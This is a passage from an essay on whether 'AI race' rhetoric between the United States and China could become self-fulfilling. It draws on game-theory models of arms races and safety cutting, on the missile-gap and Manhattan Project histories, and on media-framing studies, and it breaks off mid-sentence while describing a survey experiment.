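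Race talk can also change what officials think is at stake. Putin's famous sentence described the size of the prize and did not mention what other countries were doing. Suppose such talk convinces a government in the stag hunt that being left behind would be worth −4 instead of 0. Restraint is then the better choice only if the rival is at least 86 percent likely to restrain, so a government that had accepted a 20 percent risk of the rival racing will now race too. If the talk convinces officials that winning alone is worth 5, they will think they are in a prisoner's dilemma and race whatever they expect the rival to do.

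### How a small fear can spread

The example takes the government's fear as given. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed how a very small fear can grow until it rules out restraint. In their model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building, which can be political or moral as well as financial, but not the other's. Being caught without the weapon is worse than bearing even the highest possible cost, so any government will arm if it is sure that the other will. Almost any government would prefer that neither side armed, except for a few hawks whose costs are so low that they arm whatever the other does.

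Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments' costs of arming are spread evenly between 0 and 9, being caught unarmed brings a loss of 10, and arming alone brings a gain of 0.09. Only the 1 percent of governments with costs below 0.09 are hawks. But a 1 percent chance of meeting a hawk is enough to make governments with costs up to about 0.19 arm in self-defence, which raises the chance that an opponent arms to 2.1 percent. Governments that anticipate this will arm at slightly higher costs, which raises the chance to 3.3 percent, then 4.6 percent, and to 100 percent after about two dozen rounds of the same reasoning.

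Baliga and Sjöström proved that in such cases an arms race is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that neither government would want to abandon on its own, even though each thinks it extremely unlikely that the other is a hawk. The requirement, which they call the multiplier condition, is that for any cost *c*, the share of governments with costs no higher than *c*, multiplied by the harm of being caught unarmed, must be at least *c*. Roughly, there must be, at every level of cost, enough governments with lower costs to frighten those just above them. An even spread of costs meets the condition. The chain breaks if most governments are known to have similar, fairly high costs, and it can't start if everyone knows what one side really wants.

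Baliga and Sjöström compare their arms race to a bank run, but their result supports the warning about rhetoric less than it first appears to. In the basic model, the governments reason their way into a race without anyone proclaiming it, because neither can see the other's preferences. The model therefore fails the second condition of the three-part test, that a proclamation changed what someone did.

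In Baliga and Sjöström's model, letting the governments talk improves the outcome. Before deciding whether to arm, each announces that it is a "hawk" or a "dove". These messages are cheap talk, meaning they are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs. In one equilibrium, the toughest and the most peaceful governments say "dove", while those in between say "hawk". The in-between governments care most about matching what the opponent does, and saying "hawk" removes their uncertainty about what that will be. If both say "hawk", neither arms, because a real hawk would have said "dove". If the messages differ, both arm. If both say "dove", they hold back unless one of them is lying, which is rare. If real hawks are rare enough, talking reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

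This is a good argument for the official talks that Scharre and others wanted, but a weaker one for asking officials to soften their language, because in this equilibrium harsh words can be informative and even useful. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. They also point out that talking beforehand doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side already knows the other will arm.

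### Provocation by a third party

Much of the talk about an AI race has come from people who do not decide what governments do, such as executives, advisers and commentators. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström added such a person, whom they call an extremist, to their model. The extremist can only make a public statement. He knows the preferences of the government in country A but not those of its opponent, country B, and everyone knows what he wants. If he is a hawk, he wants A to be aggressive and B to stay peaceful.

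A hawkish extremist usually has reason to keep quiet, because provoking B is bad for him too. He speaks up only when A's government is wavering, meaning it would stay peaceful if left alone but turn aggressive if frightened. B's government infers this from his outburst and becomes aggressive, unless it is one of the few that never would. A's government expects this and becomes aggressive too. The two governments end up in a conflict that neither wanted, even though each correctly predicted the other's behaviour.

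Both countries are worse off than if the extremist did not exist. Even A's hawks, who would have been aggressive anyway, are worse off because they now face a more aggressive opponent. The extremist's silence also does damage, because B infers from it that A is not wavering and is therefore more likely to be a hawk. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is the clue.

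This model is the closest one here to the scholars' warning, because in it an outsider's brief public statement causes two governments to fight. But that result depends on some strict conditions.

One requirement is that aggression by either side must make the other more aggressive, a property economists call strategic complements. If aggression makes the other side back down instead, a hawk has no influence. A pacifist does have influence in that case, but he makes the opposing government bolder as well as making his own more peaceful. Using a bargaining model, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) found in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* that strategic complements arise where conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Being first to AGI might bring a very large advantage, but a war between nuclear powers would do great damage, so it is unclear whether the AI contest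 meets both conditions.

The extremist must also choose his moments, because B learns something from his statement only if he would not have made it at another time. A senator or chief executive who announces a race with China every month, whatever the government's mood, gives Beijing no information about that mood. A pacifist is powerless for the same reason in situations where aggression provokes aggression. Everyone knows he would call for calm in any circumstances, so nobody learns anything when he does. This result is a problem for scholars who hoped to prevent a race by asking people to stop talking about one.

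The paper's real cases are also much more violent than a speech about AI. They include Ariel Sharon's September 2000 visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, which helped set off the second Palestinian uprising, and the December 2001 attack on India's parliament by militants sponsored by Pakistani intelligence. One extension of the model is easier to imagine in AI policy. Baliga and Sjöström suppose that a leader who answers a provocation aggressively becomes more popular, while one who doesn't looks weak, as Jimmy Carter did during the Iranian hostage crisis. If the reward is large enough, and some technical conditions hold, the aggressive response becomes the only equilibrium, and the two governments can no longer agree to ignore the provocation. An American politician who fears looking soft on China is in much the same position.

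### Cutting safety in a race already under way

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. The model assumes that several teams are already competing to build the first powerful AI, and predicts how much safety each will give up to win. It is therefore relevant to the prediction that developers would cut corners, but it explains little about how a race begins because it leaves out the choice of whether to race.

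Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. If it does, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 minus its own enmity, which runs from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

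Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three cases: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give when the maximum capability is 2, which is high enough for differences in capability to outweigh differences in caution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
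|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity nearly halves the risk in the columns where the risk is above zero. Extra teams usually increase the risk, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Surprisingly, the risk in this model is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead has less reason to gamble. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on how hostile they are and how much skill matters.

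Race framing would most plausibly change the model's enmity variable. If zero-sum language leads officials to see Chinese success as a catastrophe, the model implies that they will accept a higher risk of an actual catastrophe to prevent it. Armstrong and colleagues offer no evidence that language has this effect. They treat enmity as a fixed number and suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

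The information result also implies that an accurate report that China is close behind can be as dangerous as an exaggerated one. When everyone's capability is known, the leading team sets its safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.5 accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster. If someone wrongly persuaded that team that its lead was only 0.1, it would accept a 90 percent chance, as would a team that knew its lead really was 0.1.

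Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, generalised the model by letting luck affect who wins. They added a variable, decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since each safeguard a state drops gives it a larger advantage. Publicly known capabilities were riskier than private ones only when decisiveness was high. In less decisive races, public knowledge reduced the risk on balance, because states that found they were far apart competed less, and this outweighed the added danger when states found they were close.

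Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a state that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability, and so takes more risk than it would if it knew the truth. One of their examples is the American overestimate of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. But they also cite work in which a competitor that learns it is far behind gives up, which lowers the risk. Exaggerating a rival's strength should therefore do the most harm when it makes the contest look close rather than lost. Allison and Schmidt's claim that America had only a narrow lead would be the more dangerous kind of exaggeration if it was wrong and officials believed it.

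Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Putin's line about ruling the world to show why the prize in an AI race might be too large for states to bargain over shares of it. That is a reasonable assumption for a model of a winner-take-all contest, but it builds in one of the disputed beliefs, about how much the winner gets.

The length of the race also matters. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a race in which developers must complete a number of steps, earning a little at each one and a huge prize at the end. Those who skip precautions save money and move faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains, and an inspector may catch them. Han and colleagues simulated a population in which developers tend to copy whoever is doing well, rather than calculating the best strategy. Some developers always took precautions, some never did, and some began by taking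 them and then did whatever their opponent had done in the previous round.

When the prize was many steps away, earnings along the way mattered more than finishing first, and safe strategies took over. When it was near, reckless developers won unless the risk of a setback was very high. Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast. If the risk of a setback is above 78 percent, developers choose safety without regulation. If it is below 33 percent, recklessness is better even for the group as a whole. Between those figures, everyone would be better off if all were safe, but the population drifts into recklessness. Han and colleagues think regulation of a short race would help in this middle range. With more than two developers, the range grows until no level of risk is high enough to make regulation unnecessary.

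This gives some support to Pascal and Hwang's objection to talk of a finish line. A government that believes AGI is two years away has more reason to cut corners than one that expects decades of gradual improvement, even if both view China the same way. However, the model uses the actual distance to the prize, so applying it to the distance people believe in requires a further, fairly safe assumption.

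### Which game are governments playing?

These models show that the scholars' reasoning is coherent. Governments can be rational and mostly peaceful and still race because each expects the other to. Whether real governments are in that position depends on how they value the outcomes, which can't be determined mathematically.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would be a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the premises of those who want to race: superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and want to survive. If so, they argue, a country close to building it would invite a pre-emptive attack. Losing control of a system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be disastrous, and whoever commanded it could overthrow the government at home. Each state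 should therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would build it only if it feared that another state was about to.

They add that the worse a mutual race would be, the less certain a state needs to be of its rival's restraint. In the two-state example, if the value of a mutual race falls from 2 to 0.5, restraint is worthwhile as long as the rival is at least one-third likely to restrain. But if the winner would gain a decisive advantage, being the only state to hold back would also be terrible. If that payoff falls from 0 to −4 as well, the required confidence rises to about 82 percent. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion that imperfect verification would be enough is sound if losing the race is hardly worse than running it, but much less secure if losing means subjection to the winner.

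In one of their own illustrations, the decision to build a superintelligence depends on a belief about a rival. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it builds. If American officials had put the chance of a Chinese project at 5 percent, they would have waited by the same reasoning. Anyone who could change that estimate, through good intelligence or repetition, could change the decision.

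It is hard to tell from governments' behavior whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in both. A state would act differently in the two games only if it had good reason to think the other would hold back. It would then hold back too in a stag hunt, but race to gain an advantage in a prisoner's dilemma. Governments rarely give each other that kind of assurance, especially when they think they are racing.

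The answer may also differ among the three contests called the AI race. A country gains from spreading AI through its industry regardless of what other countries do, so talk of rivalry should make little difference there. In the military contest and the contest for AGI, accidents or a war could undo the benefits of winning, which makes a stag hunt more plausible. Katzke and Futerman limit their argument to superintelligence and think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

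All the models except the one with the extremist also leave out domestic politics. They treat each state as a single decision-maker trying to guess what another will do, but much race talk is meant for voters, budget committees or regulators at home.

### Watching people play

Role-playing exercises have people play these calculating states. The best documented one for AI is Intelligence Rising, whose creators include Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game typically lasts four to five hours and has four teams, representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. The designers tried to make a shorter version but found it didn't work.

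*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of the people who ran 43 games over four years. It reports that races between the teams were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players negotiated agreements, but whether these would hold was a recurring problem. This looks more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, since the players apparently saw a benefit in mutual restraint but had trouble trusting each other to keep to it.

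The exercise is weak evidence about real governments, though, and even weaker evidence about the effect of rhetoric. Volunteers who play the Chinese government for an afternoon don't answer to voters, generals or party rivals, and they lose nothing if the game ends in catastrophe. The designers also in effect chose the payoffs when they wrote rules for how much a lead is worth and how dangerous haste is. Avin works at Cambridge, where Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their warning, so the exercise is not a fully independent check on it.

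The larger difficulty is that nobody varied the framing. Players know before their first move that the game is about an AI race, so if they race, the cause could be the label, the rules, their opponents' behaviour or the wish to win. To separate these, the organisers would have to randomly assign groups to play the same game under different descriptions, telling some that they were in a race and others that they were managing a shared technology, and then compare how often groups raced under each description.

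## Earlier arms races begun on mistaken beliefs

The nuclear age offers better evidence than a game, because governments were spending real money against real enemies. Belfield and Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) describes two occasions when American experts wrongly believed they were in a race and hurried to win it. In the early 1940s they feared a German atomic bomb, and in the late 1950s they feared a Soviet lead in long-range missiles.

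### The missile gap

The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union could send a warhead to another continent. American officials began to fear a "missile gap," in which the Soviet Union might within a few years have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), enough to destroy American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate. Moscow would then be able to attack or threaten to attack.

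The table gives American estimates of the number of Soviet ICBM launchers. The 1960 forecasts come from a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the revised ones from the September 1961 intelligence estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
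| CIA, in 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, in 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, in 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The true figure for 1961 was four. Belfield and Ruhl, quoting the memoir of the former nuclear adviser Daniel Ellsberg, write that the 1961 estimate itself counted four Soviet missiles at one site, against about forty American ones. The text of the estimate doesn't support this, as the table shows. The historian John Prados said in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that the number never appeared in an American estimate of Soviet strength at the time. The correction hardly affects the argument, since even 25 launchers would have been an eighth of the Air Force's forecast.

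Several parties had reasons to encourage the mistaken belief in a missile gap. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power, according to Greg Thielmann in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The US Air Force stood to gain money for its own missiles, and the Democrats gained an election issue. Until January 1960, the Pentagon also gave Congress figures for what the Soviet Union could build, which people easily mistook for forecasts of what it would build.

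The Soviet decision was almost the reverse of what Americans feared. In late 1959 Khrushchev concluded that he was spending too much on the armed forces. He cut conventional forces and relied for security on missiles that would take years to develop, the historian Timothy Naftali told an audience at the JFK Library. Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missile strength was meant to cover the years until those missiles were ready.

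John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and acted on it as soon as he took office. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Kahan and Long, 1972) reports that his first defence plan tripled the production rate of Polaris missile submarines and doubled the production capacity for Minuteman land-based ICBMs. Within months, satellite photographs had shown that any gap favoured the United States, and the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said so publicly in October 1961.

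The build-up continued anyway. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, called it a "hedge" in case the Soviet Union used its factories to build a large force later. Bargaining inside the Pentagon probably mattered at least as much. The journalist Fred Kaplan, on the same JFK Library panel, said the Joint Chiefs wanted 2,000 Minuteman missiles and the White House wanted 600. McNamara settled on 1,000 and told Kennedy he could not get the Chiefs any lower. In 1963 Kennedy repeatedly asked for a study of how the missile-gap story had arisen. Naftali suspects Kennedy wanted the study to help him argue for a smaller order.

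### Did the Soviet Union respond?

Kahan and Long think the Soviet Union responded to the American buildup in two stages. Khrushchev now faced a large American force, and the United States knew where his few missiles were. Putting medium-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 was a quick, cheap way to redress the balance. When that failed, Soviet leaders concluded that there was no quick way to do it. After Khrushchev's fall, his successors expanded the ICBM force from about 200 missiles in late 1964 to 730 in 1967. The United States, in turn, decided in 1965 to buy missiles with multiple warheads.

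Naftali gives more weight to Gilpatric's speech. The Kennedys had a private channel to Khrushchev, but nobody in the administration suggested using it to tell him that they had seen through his bluff. The public announcement destroyed his security strategy, and he responded by putting pressure on the United States around the world. If Naftali is right, the most provocative statement in the affair was accurate. The critics of AI race framing mostly worried about exaggeration, but a government can also alarm its rival by truthfully announcing that it is winning.

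There is a good case that the Soviet Union would have built missiles even without the American build-up. The September 1961 estimate judged that urgent work on a second-generation ICBM had begun in about 1958, well before Kennedy's build-up, and that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a hawkish American think tank, rejects the idea that American arming drove Soviet arming, and argues that American restraint did not lead to Soviet restraint either. But the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) found no evidence that Moscow was trying to match American numbers, and the great Soviet expansion came later. The American build-up probably made the Soviet force larger than it would otherwise have been.

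The missile gap therefore only partly passes the three-part test. The race in ICBMs was much weaker than Americans proclaimed, so the case meets the relaxed form of the first condition. Belief in the gap evidently sped up American production in early 1961, though it is uncertain how sincerely Kennedy held that belief. Kahan and Long say his officials genuinely feared falling behind, while Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the common story that Kennedy was kept uninformed until he became president. McNamara had stopped believing in the gap before the final order for 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which owed more to caution and Pentagon politics than to that belief. The last condition, that American conduct produced the race, holds if Kahan and Long are right about Soviet motives.

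### The German bomb

The earlier fear of a German atomic bomb had a better basis. According to HistoryNet, German physicists had begun research on uranium two years before the Americans, and Germany had quickly repaired a captured Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which one type of reactor needs. Scientists such as Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they could not accept a Nazi monopoly on the weapon.

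Germany gave up the race almost as soon as the Americans seriously entered it. In June 1942 its armaments chief, Albert Speer, and its nuclear physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Hitler decided against an all-out effort. German research continued on a small scale, while spending on the Manhattan Project, the American programme, grew to 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product in 1944.

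In November 1944, an Allied scientific intelligence mission under the physicist Samuel Goudsmit reached Strasbourg and found papers proving that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind even in reactor research. Goudsmit later pointed out, in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, that the discovery came eight months before the first American test.

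The discovery did not stop the project. The United States had two bombs ready by August 1945, after Germany's defeat, and dropped them on Japan. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, argues that the project's aim had gradually shifted from deterring Germany to a first strike on Japan. He thinks this explains why early enthusiasts such as Szilard came to oppose the project.

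The German case meets the second condition more clearly than the missile gap does, because fear of a German bomb drove both the American and the British projects, according to Holloway in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. It also meets the first, because Germany had no comparable programme. But the fear was not self-fulfilling, since Germany never joined the race. Germany could hardly have responded to a project whose secrecy, as Wellerstein notes in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013), was designed mainly to keep Germans from learning of it. Wellerstein found very little published on what they did learn.

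The Soviet Union responded to the American bomb. Stalin's atomic project was small until August 1945. He saw the bombing of Hiroshima as a move against his country, and two weeks after it he turned the project into a crash programme. Belfield and Ruhl add that without an American bomb, Soviet spies would have had no bomb secrets to steal. A false belief about Germany thus hastened a real race with the Soviet Union, a possibility that Merton's bank example doesn't include. But the American effort began with private fears and had nothing to do with public talk of a race.

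### When a mistaken build-up is still reasonable

Belfield and Ruhl write that the scientists of 1942 were right to press ahead, given how little was known about the German programme. To distinguish such cases from worse ones, they use an idea from Charles Glaser, whom Scharre cited for the view that competing is sometimes rational. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) asks whether building up arms is the best way for a state to protect itself. Arming is "suboptimal" when it is poorly matched to the state's security situation, and it then makes the state less safe and war needlessly likely.

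A decision based on a false belief can therefore still be reasonable, depending largely on when it was made. The Manhattan Project was a sensible precaution against Germany in 1942 but not after Strasbourg. Kennedy's acceleration in early 1961 is partly excusable for the same reason. Keeping the programme after September 1961 needs a different defence, and McNamara gave one in his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*. He said that security depends on assuming the "worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. By then the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 more on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers.

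Events seemed to support him. Kahan and Long report that between 1966 and 1969 the Soviet Union built a substantially larger force than even American "worst case" estimates had predicted. The hedge was prudent if the Soviet Union would have built that force anyway, but if it was responding to the American missiles, the hedge helped cause the danger it was meant to cover. The Soviet buildup fits both explanations, which is the problem Merton had in mind when he wrote of a "reign of error".

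### A threat that came early

American intelligence also made the opposite mistake. Houghton, in a University of Maryland study, describes a consensus among American scientists, soldiers, spies and politicians that the Soviet Union would probably not have an atomic bomb before 1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The failure confused American leaders all the more because the same intelligence services had been right about Germany five years earlier.

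People who warn about China can fairly cite this case. An official who in 1948 dismissed talk of a nuclear race as exaggerated would have been badly wrong, and Stalin's programme was serious whatever Americans said about it. Complacency didn't produce restraint either, because the shock of the test gave new impetus to work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which President Truman announced in January 1950. A study he ordered after the test also called for a rapid military build-up, although this became politically realistic only with the Korean War. Holloway notes that the Soviet test was twenty months behind Moscow's own schedule. Better intelligence would have given Truman longer to prepare and perhaps less reason to hurry.

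Belfield and Ruhl chose two cases in which the fear was mistaken, so their history cannot show how often such fears are mistaken. But the Air Force forecast 200 missiles and there turned out to be four, which shows that able people with access to secrets can overestimate a rival's arsenal fiftyfold.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The missile gap ended because satellites could photograph launch sites. The photographs were harder to dismiss than the word of Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, who had also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Naftali observed that a president can always suspect a lone spy of lying. The error still lasted nearly four years, even though it concerned large objects in fixed places.

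Satellite photos can show a data centre but not what the software inside it can do. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can easily fake advances in AI, and that others may then spend heavily trying to copy abilities nobody has. Such a deception would be harder to expose than Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missiles. Released models are easier to check because rivals can test them, which no American could do with a Soviet missile. Military systems and unreleased models are much closer to the missile case.

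In 1961, officials could learn nearly everything they needed to know about the balance from a correct count. For AI, it is unclear what to count. In 2022, Belfield and Ruhl answered warnings of an "AI gap" by pointing to American and allied strength in chips, influential research and talent. But a country can lead in all of these inputs while a rival puts AI to better military use.

A bigger difference is that AI has civilian uses. An unnecessary ICBM is almost pure waste, whereas an AI system built out of misplaced fear of China may still write software or help doctors. A mistaken AI build-up could therefore be less harmful, unless haste makes the systems dangerous. Civilian demand also makes the second condition harder to establish. Only governments buy ICBMs, so historians can ask what Washington would have ordered if it hadn't believed in a missile gap, but companies have their own reasons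 to build AI.

The comparison is closest for a state programme with a single goal and a feared rival. In 2024, a US congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. The original Manhattan Project was meant to beat Germany to the atomic bomb, but it continued after its leaders learned that Germany had dropped out of the race.

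## Text counts and survey experiments on race language

Researchers have directly measured how often AI is described as a race and whether reading such a description changes what people want their government to do. The counts help show whether race talk spread, and the experiments give evidence on whether it had any effect, at least on ordinary citizens.

### From 300 search results to 50,000

Zwetsloot and colleagues opened their 2018 review of Kai-Fu Lee's book by noting that Google results for "AI arms race" had grown from fewer than 300 before 2016 to more than 50,000 by November 2018. By then, the news database LexisNexis was adding an article on the subject almost every week.

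The dramatic Google figures are a poor measure of the phrase's use. They are rough estimates that can include copies of the same article and pages that mention the phrase only to attack it, as the review itself does. They also aren't adjusted for the enormous growth in writing about AI in those years, when almost any phrase containing "AI" would have shown a steep climb. The LexisNexis count of one article a week is fairly small.

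For *Mainframes*, researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles that the news agency Reuters, the defence site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. They looked for what they called the competition frame, meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, whether governments or companies. Phrases that counted included "arms race", "Sputnik moment", "battle for talent" and "AI rivalry".

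The researchers also recorded whether each use was meant to motivate a change in policy, explain the state of the world or criticise the frame. Explanation was the most common purpose, though motivation and critique increased over time. Among Americans, people in the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department most often used the frame to motivate policy change. Abroad, members of the French and Russian governments did so most often, which fits Hollande's and Putin's remarks of 2017.

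The number of articles using the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. CSET's researchers thought the share fell because reporting on AI had become more varied and sophisticated.

Three outlets are a small sample, and two of them are for readers with a special interest in defence or foreign policy. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), written for CSET, repeated the count on 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources. Of these articles, 125,567 mentioned AI between 2012 and 2020. The competition frame occurred 1,702 times, more than any of the other three frames tested (killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush). Yet more than 95 percent of the articles on AI used none of the four frames, and many of those were plain financial reports.

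The share again peaked in 2015, then fell and levelled out, so race language in the press grew mainly because coverage of AI grew. In 2020 the frame occurred 728 times, or in 1.3 percent of that year's AI articles. Those figures imply about 56,000 AI articles in 2020, nearly half the nine-year total. The average share over the nine years works out at 1.4 percent.

### Was 2017 the turning point?

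By CSET's figures, the race frame's share of AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan and Putin's lesson, where accounts of AI race talk usually start. This weakens the argument from timing that favoured those alarmed by China's progress. China's plan came before Putin and Schmidt spoke, but after the English-language press had begun to describe AI as a contest, so the order of events no longer rules out that race talk influenced the plan. It would still be a stretch to conclude that Chinese planners were responding to a small number of articles in 2015, and the 2016 Go match is a much more likely influence.

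Some of the 2015 language probably came from people who opposed a race. That year's open letter against autonomous weapons warned of a global AI arms race, and a news report that quoted the warning could easily have counted towards the competition frame. Imbrie and colleagues note that stories about killer robots also peaked in 2015, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was unusually active.

A bigger flaw in the method is that it mixed struggles between states with struggles between companies, because the search looked for mentions of AI within 20 characters of words such as "battle", "competition", "conflict" or "superiority". Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for 509 of the 1,702 uses, or about 30 percent, and a company's press release is more likely to be about its competitors than about China. The *New York Times* accounts for only 105, and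 it used the killer-robots frame more often. *RheFrameDetect* (2021), a program that detects such frames automatically, is equally broad. One of its model examples is a sentence about a Chinese company that beats Facebook and IBM in speech-processing competitions.

So these counts cannot show when the US–China story in particular began to spread. Other evidence suggests it spread gradually. At a hearing in the autumn of 2016, Senator Ted Cruz was already warning against ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026). *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the harsher phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in Wired. According to that article, talk of a new cold war arms race over AI had become pervasive in the American media by the summer of 2018.

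He and Heeks also explain that the choice of phrase matters because "AI competition" can describe ordinary rivalry, while "arms race" and "cold war" present the other country as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. CSET put "battle for talent" and "arms race" in the same category. If writers had moved from "battle for talent" to "arms race" after 2017, that category's share would have stayed flat even as the language hardened in the way Zwetsloot and colleagues feared.

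### After ChatGPT

CSET's counts stop in 2020, two years before the chatbot ChatGPT made AI a household subject. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 news articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. Media attention to AI rose tenfold. Experts and political leaders became more prominent in the coverage, and writers connected AI more closely with danger. The study did not count race language, but if the share of articles using it had stayed at 1.3 percent, there would still have been ten times as many of them. People who thought in 2023 that race talk had surged could therefore have been right.

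Estimates for the following years depend heavily on the method. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, sorted 300 randomly chosen articles from three leading American newspapers into eight dominant frames. Most of the frames concerned subjects other than a race, such as a possible AI bubble, misinformation and jobs. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, got a very different result from 300,000 words by politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and members of the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Four metaphors dominated the texts, including one he calls "Journey-Race".

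The two results are compatible. Stone studied people who were arguing about AI, whereas newspapers also print earnings reports and product reviews. He also looked for metaphors, which can invoke a race without using the word, as when a speaker worries that Europe is "falling behind." Stone later complained in *Narrative Frames* (2026) that studies of political metaphor use inconsistent definitions and methods, which is also true of the studies of AI race language.

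The evidence for Congress consists of examples. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". By early 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had titled a hearing "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party". At another hearing, Representative Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, said that talk of winning the AI race with China had become "commonplace", and worried that members kept repeating it without a strategy. Moore's complaint is better evidence than one more example would be, because he was describing what he heard from his colleagues.

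Nobody appears to have published a year-by-year count of AI race language in congressional speeches or party platforms. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) marks passages of about three lines in six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and groups them by theme. Close reading like this picks up arguments that a keyword search would miss, but six hearings in two years are too few to establish a trend. Rerunning CSET's search might not work either. The search terms that Imbrie and colleagues list include "arms race" but not "race" alone, so the search could miss "win the AI race", which is now the standard wording.

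There seems to be no count of Chinese-language sources. Rendall and colleagues, like Ó hÉigeartaigh, describe the race narrative as mainly American, but these are informed impressions. Beijing uses "cold war mentality" as an accusation against American policy, so a simple search would wrongly count each accusation as cold war talk. He and Heeks suspect that the accusations have themselves helped to make the narrative popular.

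### What happens when people read about a race

The experiment closest to the scholars' warning is almost as old as the warning. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 Americans for the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Everyone in the experiment read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. A randomly chosen control group read nothing more. Each of the other groups read one additional text:

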